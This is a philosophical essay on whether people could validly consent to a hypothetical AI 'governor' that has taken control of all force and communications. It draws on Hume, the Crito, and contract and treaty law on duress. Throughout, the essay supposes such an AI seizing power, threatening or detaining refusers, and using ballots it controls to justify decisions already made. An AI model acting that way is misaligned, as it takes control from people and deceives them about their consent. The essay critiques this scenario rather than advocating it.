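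The governor's defenders would face the same choice. Either the governor has no right to obedience from people who decline to consent, or those people's duty to obey comes from something other than consent. In the second case, the defenders would have to identify that source, and it might also explain everyone else's duty, making consent unnecessary.

Klosko also considers harsher schemes. A state could deny public parks, state schools and student loans to people who decline to consent, though he thinks it would then have to reduce their taxes and let them arrange substitutes. It could even withdraw police protection, and he pictures these people wearing special clothing so that the police know not to help them. He calls this "Hobbes's choice". The penalty would be severe enough that almost everyone would consent. It would not count as coercion in his sense if it only returned people to life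 without a government.

People without a government could defend themselves and band together, and Klosko thinks that no functioning state can permit this. If a state stops them, it makes them worse off than they would be without a government, and the choice between accepting its rule and living without it becomes coercive. An AI governor would have the same problem on a larger scale because it controls all force. It would have to give some of that force up before it could truthfully offer people life without its rule.

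### Consenting to a ruler whose reasoning people cannot follow

Even people who could safely decline would have to know what they were accepting. Ward cites the philosopher Keith Hyams for the view that consent fails when people don't understand that their act counts as consent, or have false beliefs about its background or consequences. The governor could explain in its announcement that the act counts as consent. False beliefs are harder to rule out, because people may be unable to follow the reasoning behind a superintelligence's decisions.

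People can consent to something without fully understanding it. Edward accepts that a person who signs a contract without reading the small print consents to what it contains. Puryear requires only that people could reasonably be expected to know in general terms what they are consenting to, since travellers rarely know the details of foreign law. Simmons mentions consenting to a friend's handling of one's finances. If the friend is a brilliant investor, you could authorise his trades without understanding any of them.

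If you let a friend trade with your savings but not sell your house, you still know what you have authorised. You know he could lose your money, and you can check what he tells you against the bank's records. People who consent to majority rule know less about what they will get, because they can't predict what future majorities will decide. But they are familiar with how human majorities behave, and they can understand the limits a constitution sets.

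By contrast, consent to "the governor's rule" has no stated limits. The governor could publish some, but because it controls communications, people would depend on it to tell them whether it was keeping to those limits. On Hyams's view, their consent would be invalid if the governor's account were false. It might be valid otherwise, but neither they nor anyone judging the claim could tell whether the account was true.

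Hyams also requires consenting people to have the general competence to consent. Adults don't lose this competence when they deal with someone much cleverer, so a superintelligence's intellect doesn't make them as unable to consent as small children are to a contract. A patient can consent to an operation even if her surgeon is a genius. But she can also ask another surgeon for a second opinion, whereas people ruled by a superintelligence have no comparable adviser who is independent of it.

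Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, study a smaller version of the problem in AI tools that collect people's opinions and summarise what the group thinks. Designers' choices affect the result. Some tools, for instance, favour statements that win support from people who otherwise disagree. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to make such choices explicit so that people can judge whether they are legitimate and, where relevant, consent to them. People could do this without following the underlying mathematics. Similarly, the governor's subjects might know enough to consent if they understood what it aimed at, what it could not do and how to check, even if they couldn't follow its reasoning about a particular law.

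Revel and Pénigaud also warn against using these tools to make binding decisions or to justify political outcomes afterwards. The governor's advisory ballots are open to the second misuse. If the governor writes the questions, counts the votes and reports the results, it can cite a turnout of, say, 70% to support decisions it had already made, and voters can't independently check whether the decisions came first.

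## Could anyone leave? Hume's sleeping passenger

Even if the governor's subjects could check everything it told them, and so knew what they were accepting, they still couldn't leave. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared people too poor to leave their country to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep, wakes up at sea, and will drown if he gets off. Hume argued that if the poor consent to their government by staying, we might as well say that this man freely consents to the captain's authority.

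Hume called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but thought that hardly any government had ever rested on it. He therefore based the duty to obey on society's need for government instead. The passenger is one of several arguments he gives, and some of the others work even where leaving is easy.

### What Hume argued

In paragraph 23 Hume argues that someone can consent tacitly only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, but most people think they owe obedience to a particular ruler from birth. He finds it absurd to infer a choice from the conduct of people who deny having one. The governor's adult subjects remember a time before it ruled, so they can't think they were born to obey it. But they know that it asked for nobody's consent and that nothing they do will change who rules, so they don't think the matter depends on their choice either. Their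 children may come closer to thinking they were born to obey it. Hume describes a similar change in paragraph 22, where a nation gradually comes to regard a family of usurpers as its lawful princes.

In paragraph 24, Hume denies that a poor peasant or artisan has a free choice to leave his country, since he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compares him to the passenger.

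Some rulers forbid people to leave. Hume gives two examples in paragraph 25. Under the emperor Tiberius, it was a crime for a Roman knight to try to flee to the Parthians, and the ancient Muscovites banned all travel on pain of death. Hume thinks a prince would be wise to stop his subjects from emigrating in large numbers, and wouldn't lose their allegiance by doing so, although he would have taken away their choice. He infers that the duty to obey never came from choosing to stay, since it would then end when the prince took that choice away.

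The governor's defenders may like Hume's premise, because it lets a ruler lock everyone in and still keep its claim to obedience. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, Locke held that even a properly founded government becomes illegitimate over time if it gives its citizens no right to leave. Even if Hume's premise is true, it can't help show that people consented, because he uses it to argue that their duty to obey has another source.

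In paragraph 27 Hume says the truest tacit consent of this kind ever observed is that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws. Yet rulers rely on the settler's loyalty less than on a native's, the reverse of what we should expect if allegiance came from consent.

The usurper in paragraph 29 is the figure in the essay most like the governor. He banishes the lawful prince, rules for ten or twelve years and keeps such good order that nobody rebels or even grumbles, although his subjects hate what he did. Hume asks whether they have promised him allegiance merely because they have to live under him. He then imagines that the old prince returns with a foreign army and the people welcome him with joy. They live under the prince just as they lived under the usurper, so if living under a ruler were consent, they would have consented to both. Hume adds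 that their welcome doesn't make the prince their sovereign either, because they give it in the belief that he already is.

These arguments depend to different extents on how hard it is to leave.

| Hume's argument | If leaving is easy | If leaving is ruinous or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| People don't think the matter is theirs to choose (23) | Works until people come to see staying as a choice | Works |
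| The poor can't afford to go (24) | Fails | Works |
| A ruler could close the border and keep people's allegiance (25) | Works for anyone who agrees that allegiance would survive | Works for anyone who agrees that allegiance survives |
| Settlers consent more truly than natives do (27) | Natives who consider leaving and decide to stay come closer to settlers | Natives can't come closer to settlers |
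| People live under a usurper just as they do under a lawful prince (29) | Weaker, because people who hate the usurper could go | Works |

The argument from belief applies even to people who could easily leave. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, discusses a writer named Nelson, who applies Hume's reasoning to people who speak several languages, have money abroad and could easily find work there, and proposes that they at least have consented by staying. Mises Wire replies that this is a fallacy. Hume objects that some people are not free to leave, and it doesn't follow that everyone who is free to leave has consented. Someone with every means of leaving may still believe that she has owed her country allegiance since birth. Similarly, if the governor built a comfortable colony beyond its own reach and paid everyone's fare, it would have answered the argument about the passenger, but it would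 still have to show that those who stayed behind saw staying as a choice about who should rule them.

### Whether a costly choice is still a choice

Hume supplies a good reply to the passenger argument. Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), a course handout, pairs the ship example with a passage from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), in which a dangerously wounded man promises to pay a surgeon for curing him. Hume thinks the man must certainly pay, although he promised out of fear. He says the case is not very different from promising money to a robber, and that we judge the two differently only because of the public interest.

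Other examples support the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions soldiers who promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. Klosko discusses Beran's example of an innocent woman who will be convicted of murder unless she hires an expensive lawyer. She would rather not pay, but if she hires the lawyer, she owes the fee. Beran argues that being able to make such promises leaves people freer because it gives them another option in a bad situation.

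These examples show that a terrible alternative doesn't always cancel a promise. But the wounded man, the soldiers and the accused woman all promised something, so we only have to decide whether the pressure cancels their agreement. The passenger has said nothing. We would have to infer his agreement from his staying aboard, which his wish not to drown explains completely. Someone could accept that the wounded man owes the surgeon his fee and still deny that the passenger has agreed to anything.

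Puryear borrows the philosopher Michael Otsuka's example of a woman who climbs a tree only because the alternative is to be caught in a flood. Puryear agrees that such a choice is not free enough to count as consent. This test would be too strict for promises, since the wounded man doesn't want surgery for its own sake either. It works better for judging what staying aboard shows, since a passenger who stays only to avoid drowning hasn't shown what he thinks of the captain.

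### Changing the ship

Hume doesn't say who carried the passenger aboard or whether there were other ships nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the carrying may affect our judgment of the example more than it should, since few people think a state necessarily wrongs someone by governing the place where she was born. We can test this by changing the details one at a time. Each version of the example also resembles a different way an AI might come to rule.

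Suppose the passenger bought a ticket, walked aboard and is now in mid-ocean. He accepted the captain's authority when he boarded, and being unable to get off now doesn't cancel that. People might likewise elect an AI, as in Alexander's imagined election, but knowing that they could never vote it out. Those who knowingly voted for its permanent rule couldn't later complain merely that there was no way out. But a ticket is for a particular voyage, and it doesn't commit the passenger to a captain who changes course and never puts into port. Nor does it commit people who refused to board or children born at sea. Likewise, people who voted against the AI or were born after the vote wouldn't have consented to its rule through that vote.

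If the captain himself carried the sleeping man aboard, he has wronged him and can't treat the man's failure to jump overboard as permission. This version of the example is closest to the governor's case.

If a stranger carried the man aboard and the captain found him there in the morning, the captain has done nothing wrong and may fairly tell him to keep off the rigging. A gradual takeover would be more like this if competition pushed people to give up control, as *The Silent Consensus* describes, and no AI seized it. The captain's innocence removes a complaint against him, but the passenger's staying aboard still isn't a sign of agreement, because he would drown if he left. So the encyclopedia is right that how the passenger was brought aboard matters to whether the captain has wronged him, but Hume's conclusion about consent doesn't depend on it.

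In another version, the man is awake on an island that is running out of food, and several ships are about to sail. One captain sinks all the others, then offers him a berth if he promises obedience, and he explicitly promises. This captain created the danger, unlike a rescuer who finds someone already in danger and names a price. Like Klosko's hospital that spread the virus, he can't hold anyone to a promise he got that way. Klosko's plainest example is a gunman who will shoot a woman unless she promises to bring him $10,000 the next day. The chance to promise gives her an extra option, as Beran would point out, but she owes the gunman nothing.

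By Klosko's test, even a signed declaration from every person on Earth would be worthless if an AI had destroyed all other governments so that people would have to accept it. In a passage that Puryear quotes, Simmons says more broadly that consent people give only because they have no other option typically doesn't bind them, and that this is especially clear where someone removed the other options to make them consent. Because his test depends on why people agreed as well as what the ruler intended, it could also cover an AI that disabled the world's armies to prevent a war and only later asked for consent.

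Finally, suppose there is a lifeboat that any passenger may take, but the captain can winch it back whenever he likes. Hume describes a similar case in paragraph 26, where people leave their country to settle an uninhabited region, dreaming of recovering their freedom, and find that their prince still claims them as his subjects. An AI could put people in this position by letting them move to a region it promised not to govern, while keeping the power to take the region back.

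The lifeboat also shows that people can leave a ruler without leaving a place. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* reports the philosopher Allen Buchanan's distinction between emigration, which takes people beyond a state's borders, and secession, which frees them from its authority without requiring them to move. Under a worldwide ruler, secession is the only way out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes secession with the state's consent from secession without it. People in a lifeboat on a winch can secede only for as long as the captain consents.

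The boat still has some value as evidence. If hundreds of passengers had rowed away over the years and the captain had never fetched one back, we could infer more from a passenger's decision to stay than we can on a ship with no boat. But the captain may be waiting to see how many go. Hume expected a prince to let people leave until his kingdom began to empty, and then to stop them. If people may leave only while few do, we can't infer from the small number who leave that the rest would stay if everyone were free to go.

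### Socrates and the laws of Athens

The oldest argument from residence is about a man who could have left. In Plato's *Crito*, the laws of Athens remind Socrates that he had seventy years to think about their agreement, without compulsion or deception. He could have moved to Sparta or Crete, both of which he often praised. Instead he left the city only for military service and once to see the games. Even at his trial he could have proposed exile as his punishment, and the city would have let him go.

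This is far better evidence of agreement than anything the passenger did. Socrates knew of other cities that he admired, and could have moved to one without losing his property. The laws add that they never simply demanded obedience, because a citizen who thought a command was wrong could try to persuade them that it was.

The argument's strength depends on how free Socrates was to leave, though. It hardly applies to an Athenian too poor to travel, and it doesn't apply at all to a slave. Socrates himself had worse options after the trial, when the laws warn him that if he escapes, well-governed cities such as Thebes and Megara will treat him as an enemy. If every city had been closed to him all his life, his seventy years in Athens would have shown very little about what he thought of its laws.

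Hume knew of no ancient text except Plato's *Crito* that bases the duty to obey on a promise. He found its conclusion odd because the Whigs of his day used the idea of a contract to defend a right to resist kings, whereas Socrates uses it to argue that he must stay in prison and die.

The Crito also contains arguments that don't depend on being able to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies appeals to what Socrates owes the city for his upbringing, to fairness towards his fellow citizens, and to the damage done when private individuals ignore the courts. A governor that educated people and kept order might try to use any of these, but they would be reasons to obey it without consent. It couldn't use the argument from agreement, because the Laws can take Socrates' staying in Athens as a compliment only if he was free to move to somewhere like Sparta, and the governor's subjects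 have nowhere else to go.

### Making exit real

Most people today are not in Socrates's position, but some defenders of consent want to put them there. Beran's three options of emigration, secession and a dissenters' territory are meant to do this. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, asks for much the same options and argues that a state has the consent of everyone who stays if it offers them all and tells people that staying means consenting.

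Dietrich tests this on a socialist who wants to secede and found a society without private property, but nobody will join him. The only secession he could join is a vegan republic that some ecologists are planning, and he prefers to stay where he is. Dietrich thinks the socialist has consented to the existing state, because he has every option he could have without forcing other people into his project. The governor's subjects, by contrast, may have plenty of willing companions, but the governor stops them all from leaving.

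Klosko doubts that Beran's options are good enough even in an ordinary state. Emigrants need another country to admit them. A university lecturer might have to give up a permanent post, and nobody can take a family, a neighbourhood and a culture along. Beran says little about what life in the dissenters' territory would be like, and Klosko expects it to have all the drawbacks of emigration as well as a stigma. Secession helps only people who would consent to the new government and who live in a concentrated group where most want to secede. Beran mentions that single families might secede, but doesn't pursue the idea.

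Klosko also thinks that a demand to consent or leave is coercive in itself. Someone is living at home, and the state creates a severe problem for him in order to get his promise. This makes the state more like the gunman than the surgeon, although the state has usually been providing him with benefits for years.

The demand also assumes that whoever makes it has the right to send people away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, in which a window washer swings into the boardroom, proposes a time for the next meeting and asks if anyone objects. The directors' silence doesn't count as consent, because he had no authority to ask. The encyclopedia replies that where nobody yet has authority, anyone may propose an arrangement and invite objections, as long as people can object without fear. The governor could make such a proposal, but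 people who turned it down would be entitled to stay in their homes. If it told them to accept its rule or leave, it would be claiming the authority it was asking them to grant.

### Whether the argument condemns every government

Beran's emigrants still end up under another government. In another passage that Puryear quotes, Simmons points out that none of us can avoid living in some state, and that all states make "the same core demands on us". This is the best reply the governor's defenders have to Hume.

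A Norwegian who dislikes being governed may be able to move to Chile, but the government there will also tax her, forbid things and send the police if she disobeys. She can change governments but can't live without one. If Hume's passenger hasn't consented because he can't leave the ship, it seems that she hasn't consented either, and that Norway has no more consent than the AI does. Yet hardly anyone thinks Norway treats its people as a kidnapper would. The AI's defenders can therefore say that the argument about the passenger must be wrong.

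Hume would have accepted that Norwegians haven't consented, since he thought few people anywhere had. Dietrich agrees that hardly any state has its citizens' consent, but he thinks this shows that states fail the test, not that the test is mistaken. He doesn't conclude that we should abolish states. People have a moral duty not to murder or steal whether or not they have consented to a government, and a state may be a lesser evil than having none. So one can deny that Norwegians have consented without equating their government with a kidnapper.

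Even if Norway lacks consent too, that would not show that anyone had consented to the governor. The defenders can then argue that whatever else justifies Norway's rule also justifies the governor's. That might be true, but they would no longer be claiming that people agreed to the governor's rule.

The comparison also leaves out the limits on Norway's power. The government depends on officials, workers and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate, and much of life goes on without it. Someone who dislikes it can have little to do with it for months at a time. This makes living under Norway much less like being trapped, but when it comes to leaving, the difference is one of degree. A ship's passenger cannot get off at sea, whether the captain controls only the helm or the food as well.

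Norwegians can also remove their government. A captain whom the passengers can replace every four years commands only while enough of them allow it. But an election doesn't give anyone a way off the ship, and no passenger can remove the captain alone. Someone who has voted against every winning captain for forty years hasn't consented to any of them by staying aboard. Hume makes a similar point about the Revolution of 1688, when a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million acquiesced willingly, but they had no choice in the matter, and anyone who refused to submit faced punishment. Modern elections let far more people share in the decision, but no one can opt out of the result. Being able to remove a government may make it legitimate in some other way, but it can't replace the consent of each person.

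The existence of other states is a better answer to Hume's argument. It doesn't help someone who wants no government at all, and Simmons is right about her. But people can consent to a particular ruler without having the option of no ruler, as a patient who needs an operation can still choose her surgeon. If the Norwegian could live well in Chile but stays in Norway because she prefers its laws on free speech or military service, her staying expresses a preference for Norway's government over Chile's, but not acceptance of the demands that both make.

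Staying can therefore express a choice between rulers once there is a second acceptable state, and further states only add options. Staying could also express a choice if several rival AIs each governed part of the world and let people move between them. If the AIs all imposed the same terms, or turned away each other's subjects, people would be no better off than under a single AI. Hume's peasant, who can't afford to go anywhere, may already have no real choice of ruler, even in a world of many states.

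But some people in a world of many states meet Hume's standard. An engineer in Chile who studies Norway's laws, moves to Oslo and settles there is the kind of well-informed foreigner Hume describes in paragraph 27. So Norway can have the tacit consent of some of the people it governs, even if most Norwegians have never consented. The governor can have no subjects like her, because it already rules everywhere a settler could come from.

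## Could anyone refuse? The law of duress

The woman with the driveway could have kept her neighbour's car off it by saying no, without moving house. People who can't leave a ruler's territory might likewise consent to its rule if they were free to refuse it, so the ruler's worldwide reach doesn't by itself rule out consent.

In the invented case, though, nobody can refuse safely. Locke and Hobbes disagreed about whether a promise made in fear can bind. Judges have needed more precise rules, because they have to tell a robbery from a hard bargain. Those rules are about agreements, and the governor has never asked for one. Suppose it now asks every adult to sign a declaration that reads, "I accept the governor's right to rule." A signature would look like express consent, which is more than the governor's defenders now claim. If duress would undermine the signatures, it would also undermine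 any tacit consent given under the same pressure.

### Four questions about pressure

In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), Lord Burrows sets out what a person has to show to escape a contract because of duress. The other side must have put her under illegitimate pressure, and the pressure must have caused her to agree. If the pressure was economic, she must also have had no reasonable alternative to giving in. This comes to four questions:

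- Did the other side put pressure on her?
- Was the pressure illegitimate?
- Did it cause her to agree?
- Did it leave her without a reasonable alternative?

Duress doesn't depend on whether the victim understood the agreement. Lord Burrows quotes a 1983 judgment in which Lord Diplock explained that a victim of duress may know the exact terms of the contract and still be able to revoke her consent. So a governor that explained itself perfectly would still have to show that it hadn't forced people to sign.

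### A threat that is only one of the reasons

The Privy Council's *Barton v Armstrong* (1973) deals with people who are threatened but also have other reasons to agree. Alexander Armstrong was chairman of Landmark, an Australian property developer, and Alexander Barton was its managing director. The two men were fighting for control of the company. In January 1967 Barton signed a deed agreeing to buy out Armstrong's interest. A year later he asked the courts to declare the deed void as far as it concerned him, because Armstrong had threatened to have him murdered.

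The trial judge believed Barton about the threats but found that he had signed mainly out of commercial necessity. The appeal court in New South Wales ruled that Barton had to prove he wouldn't have signed without the threats, and that he hadn't. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, reversed this by three votes to two. The majority held that the threats need only have been one of Barton's reasons, even if he might well have signed anyway. It also held that Armstrong had to prove that his threats had contributed nothing to Barton's decision to sign, which he couldn't do.

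Courts may ask for a stronger link when the pressure is economic. In a later case about a threat to a shipping company, Lord Goff wrote that such pressure must be "a significant cause" of the agreement.

The two dissenting judges in *Barton v Armstrong*, Lord Wilberforce and Lord Simon, said that people often act because they have no real choice, and that this "does not negate consent in law" unless the law regards that kind of pressure as illegitimate. Later judgments have taken up this point. The governor's critics therefore can't win the argument from contract law just by showing that people had no choice. They also have to explain why the pressure was illegitimate.

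### When lawful pressure counts

A threat of murder is plainly illegitimate, but a threat to do only what one is entitled to do is harder to judge. Times Travel, a travel agency in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline then flying there directly from the UK. The agency believed the airline owed it commission, and the trial judge later agreed about most of the money.

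In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end the agency's contract, and it cut the agency's fortnightly ticket allocation from 300 to 60. If this had gone on much longer, it would have put the agency out of business. The airline offered a new contract, under which the agency would give up its claims for past commission. One of the agency's directors asked to take a draft away to read carefully and get legal advice on, but the airline refused. The agency signed, and sued two years later.

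The old contract allowed the airline to cut the agency's supply of tickets and end its appointment. The agency won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. All five Supreme Court judges accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but none found it here.

Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, found that English courts had accepted such claims in only two kinds of case. In one, a person threatens to report a crime to get something for himself. In the other, a person who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the victim into a weak position, then makes her drop the claim. He held that using a monopoly to drive a hard bargain is not enough by itself.

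Lord Burrows would have gone further and found duress if the airline had known that it owed the commission and had deliberately made the agency more vulnerable. But the trial judge found that the airline genuinely believed it did not owe the largest sum, and the judge did not find bad faith over the rest.

### Forced hands and improper threats

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which the American Law Institute published in 1981, is an influential summary of American contract law. Its sections on duress, which Open Casebook's *Defenses* reprints, distinguish sharply between physical force and threats.

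Section 174 covers physical compulsion. If a man refuses to sign a contract and someone stronger grips his hand and forces it to write his name, he has not agreed to anything. The contract is void, meaning that it never had any effect. Likewise, if a governor used a machine to press sleeping people's thumbs to a screen, their thumbprints would not count as agreement.

Under section 175, a person who signs because of an improper threat, and has no reasonable alternative, does make a contract. But it is voidable, so it stands unless she chooses to set it aside. She loses that right if she later ratifies the contract, whereas a void contract cannot be ratified. English judges have used these terms less strictly. The Privy Council held that Barton's deeds were void as far as he was concerned, although nobody had physically forced his hand to sign them. Lord Burrows, by contrast, describes the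 remedy for duress as setting the contract aside.

Under the Restatement, whether a threat caused someone to agree depends on the actual victim, not on how a brave or sensible person would have reacted. A man who threatens to poison an easily frightened landowner can't defend himself by saying that no reasonable person would have believed him. Whether the victim had an alternative is judged practically. If a supplier threatens to withhold goods unless a buyer pays more, the buyer has no claim of duress if she could get them elsewhere but doesn't try. She does have a claim if she needs the goods urgently and has tried and failed to get them elsewhere.

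Under Section 176, improper threats include threats to commit a crime and threats of prosecution used to obtain a contract. Some other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair and the threat misuses the bargaining process, for example by using power "for illegitimate ends". In one illustration, a municipal water company refuses to supply a new housing development unless the developer pays far more than similar customers do. The developer has no reasonable alternative and signs. He can set the contract aside because the company has misused its power to withhold water.

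The threat needn't come from the party who benefits. Suppose a militia of the governor's admirers went door to door collecting signed declarations at gunpoint. Under section 175, the people who signed could set the declarations aside unless the governor had acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the threats, and had either given something in return or relied on the signatures in some important way. A superintelligence in control of all communications would find it hard to claim that it didn't know. The threat also needn't be against the person who signs. Someone who signs because the militia will otherwise shoot her neighbour has the same right to set her declaration aside.

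### Affirmation and the clock that may never start

Someone who could set an agreement aside can lose that right through her later conduct. Lawyers call this affirmation, and the governor's defenders might use it to argue that people's behaviour over many years can validate an agreement first made under duress.

e-lawresources' *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai Construction (The Atlantic Baron)* (1979) summarises a well-known example. In 1972 Hyundai agreed to build an oil tanker for North Ocean Shipping at a price in US dollars. After the dollar lost a tenth of its value, the shipyard threatened not to finish the tanker unless the owners paid 10% more. They had a valuable charter waiting for it, so they agreed in June 1973 and paid the extra money without protest. The yard delivered the ship in November 1974, and the owners made their claim about eight months later. The judge held that the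 contract for the extra money had been voidable for duress, but that the owners had affirmed it by waiting so long.

Once the owners had the ship, the yard could no longer threaten to withhold it. The owners could then have safely objected to the extra charge, so their silence during those eight months suggested that they had accepted it. Their silence during the previous seventeen months would have been much weaker evidence, because Hyundai still had the tanker.

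Affirmation counts only once the pressure is over, so the governor's defenders could not rely on ten years being much longer than eight months. In the passage that Lord Burrows quotes, Lord Diplock wrote that consent remains revocable unless the victim approves the agreement "after the illegitimate pressure has ceased to operate on his mind". The governor still controls everything that it could use against people who withdraw their signatures. The signatories are in a position like that of the tanker's owners before delivery, and they will remain in it if the governor's rule is permanent.

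Lord Diplock's wording leaves the defenders a reply because it concerns the victim's mind. Suppose a woman signs the declaration out of fear. Ten quiet years later, she rarely thinks about the threat and would be puzzled if anyone offered to cancel her signature. The pressure may seem to have stopped operating on her mind.

Even so, her silence is poor evidence of affirmation. Affirming an agreement means giving up a right to escape it, and an observer can't infer much from her failure to use that right unless she could have used it safely. If she had tried to withdraw her signature in the ninth year, the governor could have carried out its original threat. Under the Restatement, imprisonment can likewise amount to duress because it implies a threat of continued imprisonment. That threat remains even if the prisoner stops thinking about it.

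In ordinary life, taking back a threat is often enough to end the pressure. If a neighbour apologises for threatening you, the police and courts make him less likely to start again. The governor's subjects have no such protection, so if the governor announced that it would no longer punish withdrawals, they would be reassured only as far as they trusted it.

The same difficulty arises if the governor obtained the signatures through influence instead of threats. An Australian textbook from the CAUL OER Collective explains that a person can set aside a contract she made under undue influence, unless she waits an unreasonable time after the influence ends. A ruler that controls all communications can go on influencing people for as long as it rules.

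### Why a coerced treaty is different

International law is stricter about coercion than contract law. Under article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing its representative. That would cover a foreign minister who signed because kidnappers were holding her children. Under article 52, a treaty is void if someone obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

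Article 45 is the convention's version of affirmation. A state that knows the facts may lose its right to challenge a treaty if it expressly accepts the treaty as valid or acquiesces in its validity through its conduct. This rule applies only to the grounds in articles 46 to 50, which include error, fraud and the corruption of a representative, and in articles 60 and 62, which cover serious breaches and fundamental changes of circumstances. It leaves out articles 51 and 52, which cover coercion, so acquiescence under article 45 doesn't cure coercion, though it can cure fraud.

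A state that regained its freedom might still like the terms of a coerced treaty. It could then agree to them again, and the new treaty's validity would not depend on the signature the state gave under threat.

The convention covers treaties between states, so it wouldn't apply directly to an AI, but its approach to coercion suits the governor's case better than The Atlantic Baron does. People have to act to escape a voidable agreement, and their failure to do so may count against them, but ten years of silence can't turn a void agreement into consent. Even if the declarations were treated as void, people could still accept the governor later by signing again once they were free to refuse.

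### If the governor threatens people who won't sign

Suppose the declaration arrives with a notice that the governor will detain anyone who hasn't signed by the end of the month and cut off their home's electricity. This threat clearly puts people under pressure to sign.

The governor's defenders can't show that it is legitimate by pointing out that states detain people and enforce their laws every day and that the governor now makes the laws. That argument assumes the governor already has the authority that the declaration is supposed to give it, and without that authority its detentions are kidnappings.

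The reply would fail even if the governor were entitled to punish people for some things. In an 1866 case that Lord Hodge describes, a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes. The bank's representatives hinted that they might have the son prosecuted, which could have led to transportation for life, and the father promised to pay the debt. The House of Lords refused to hold him to it. The bank could properly have reported the son, but it couldn't use the prospect of prosecution to get a promise from his father. According to the Restatement, such a threat misuses, for private gain, a power that exists for other purposes. Similarly, a ruler entitled to imprison burglars would misuse that right if it threatened to imprison people who refused to recognise its authority.

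The 80% approval figure (which is invented) seems most useful to the defenders on causation, because they could argue that everyone who approves would have signed without the notice. *Barton v Armstrong* makes this a weak defence, because a person can have a good reason to sign and still be acting partly out of fear. The governor would have to prove that the threat played no part in the person's decision. It might prove this for a woman who signed the declaration before opening the notice, but not for everyone who tells a pollster that they approve.

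People also have no reasonable alternative. They can't buy electricity from someone else, hide from the governor or ask a court to stop it. But if the governor threatened only to close people's accounts on its chess website, most people could put up with that, and those who signed to keep their accounts would have a weak claim of duress.

Nearly all the signatures would therefore be voidable under ordinary contract law, and void under the treaty rule. They would give the governor no better claim to rule than it had before it sent out the declaration.

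### If the governor only asks

Now suppose the declaration comes with a polite letter that mentions no penalty for refusing. Everyone knows how powerful the governor is and believes that no one could resist it.

The Restatement allows a court to infer a threat from conduct as well as words, and notes that past events often imply one. If the governor spent its first year detaining people who rejected its authority, those who receive the letter will remember that, and a court could treat the letter as threatening. A threat is much harder to find if the governor has never harmed anyone for refusing, because the ability to hurt people is not in itself a threat. Most of us deal every day with people who could hurt us if they chose.

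In Times Travel, the airline had overwhelming power over the agency, and the court still found its pressure legitimate. This helps the governor less than it may seem to, because the airline was using powers that its contract gave it, while the governor got its power by taking control of things that belonged to other people.

A closer parallel is The Cenk K, a 2012 shipping case that Lord Hodge discusses. Shipowners had agreed to carry scrap metal to China for a group of charterers, but broke the contract by hiring the ship out to someone else. They promised to provide a substitute and pay full compensation, so the charterers didn't look for another ship. Once it was too late to find one, the owners offered a substitute only if the charterers dropped their claims for the delay. The charterers accepted under protest, and the arbitrators found duress. The judge upheld their decision, and Steamship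 Mutual's *Commercial Bargaining* reports that he said a past unlawful act can amount to illegitimate pressure.

The governor's letter asks people for something similar. By accepting its right to rule, they would give up their complaint about the takeover that left them unable to resist. The case also bears on a question that Klosko's hospital example left open, how to judge a ruler that takes over for one reason and only later thinks of asking for consent. For the judge, it was enough that the shipowners exploited a position their own breach had helped to create, even if they had not broken the contract in order to obtain the waiver.

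The parallel is imperfect because the shipowners had also misled the charterers after the breach, and Lord Hodge gave weight to that. A governor that had been honest since taking over would have a better defence. On Lord Burrows's approach, a sincere belief that its takeover had wronged nobody might also help the governor.

Without a stated threat, it is harder to prove that people signed out of fear, since they might have signed out of gratitude or habit. According to Steamship Mutual, courts have considered, among other things, whether the person protested at the time. The charterers in The Cenk K did, but they could protest without fearing retaliation from the shipowners, and the governor's subjects may not be able to protest without that fear.

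The remaining question is whether people have a reasonable alternative to signing. They could leave the letter unanswered. If those who did so went on living exactly as before, everyone would have a reasonable alternative, and a signature would be good evidence of consent. But in the invented case refusal isn't safe, so if the governor treats silence as refusal, leaving the letter unanswered isn't a reasonable alternative either.

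The polite letter therefore doesn't protect the governor if people have learned to fear refusing, and it may not protect a governor that exploits its own wrongful takeover. But if people know only that the governor is immensely powerful, and it has done nothing that implies a threat, an English court would probably not find duress. The critics would then need an objection that doesn't depend on threats.

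### Where contract law is a poor guide

No court has authority over the governor. A judge can cancel a deed that a man signed under threat of murder because whoever threatened him has to obey the judge. If one of the governor's subjects asked to withdraw her signature, the governor would decide the matter itself or leave it to a tribunal it could overrule. A voidable agreement stands until the victim sets it aside, so this one might stand forever. It still wouldn't be morally binding, and we can judge that people signed under duress even if we can't give them a remedy.

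As a contract, the declaration is also odd because it is hard to say what people would get from it. The governor might offer to keep supplying them with power, but it took control of the power stations without asking, and a promise not to abuse that control gives them little in return. The Privy Council took a similar view in a 2010 case that Lord Hodge describes. James Henry Ting, the former head of a collapsed company, had used forgery and false evidence to block a plan that the liquidators needed to fund their work. He dropped his opposition when they agreed not to pursue claims against him. The court set the agreement aside, observing that by withdrawing he had done no more than he should have done from the start.

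The case as first described doesn't even include a declaration, and a court can't set aside an agreement that nobody made. Duress would matter only once the defenders had shown that people had agreed to something.

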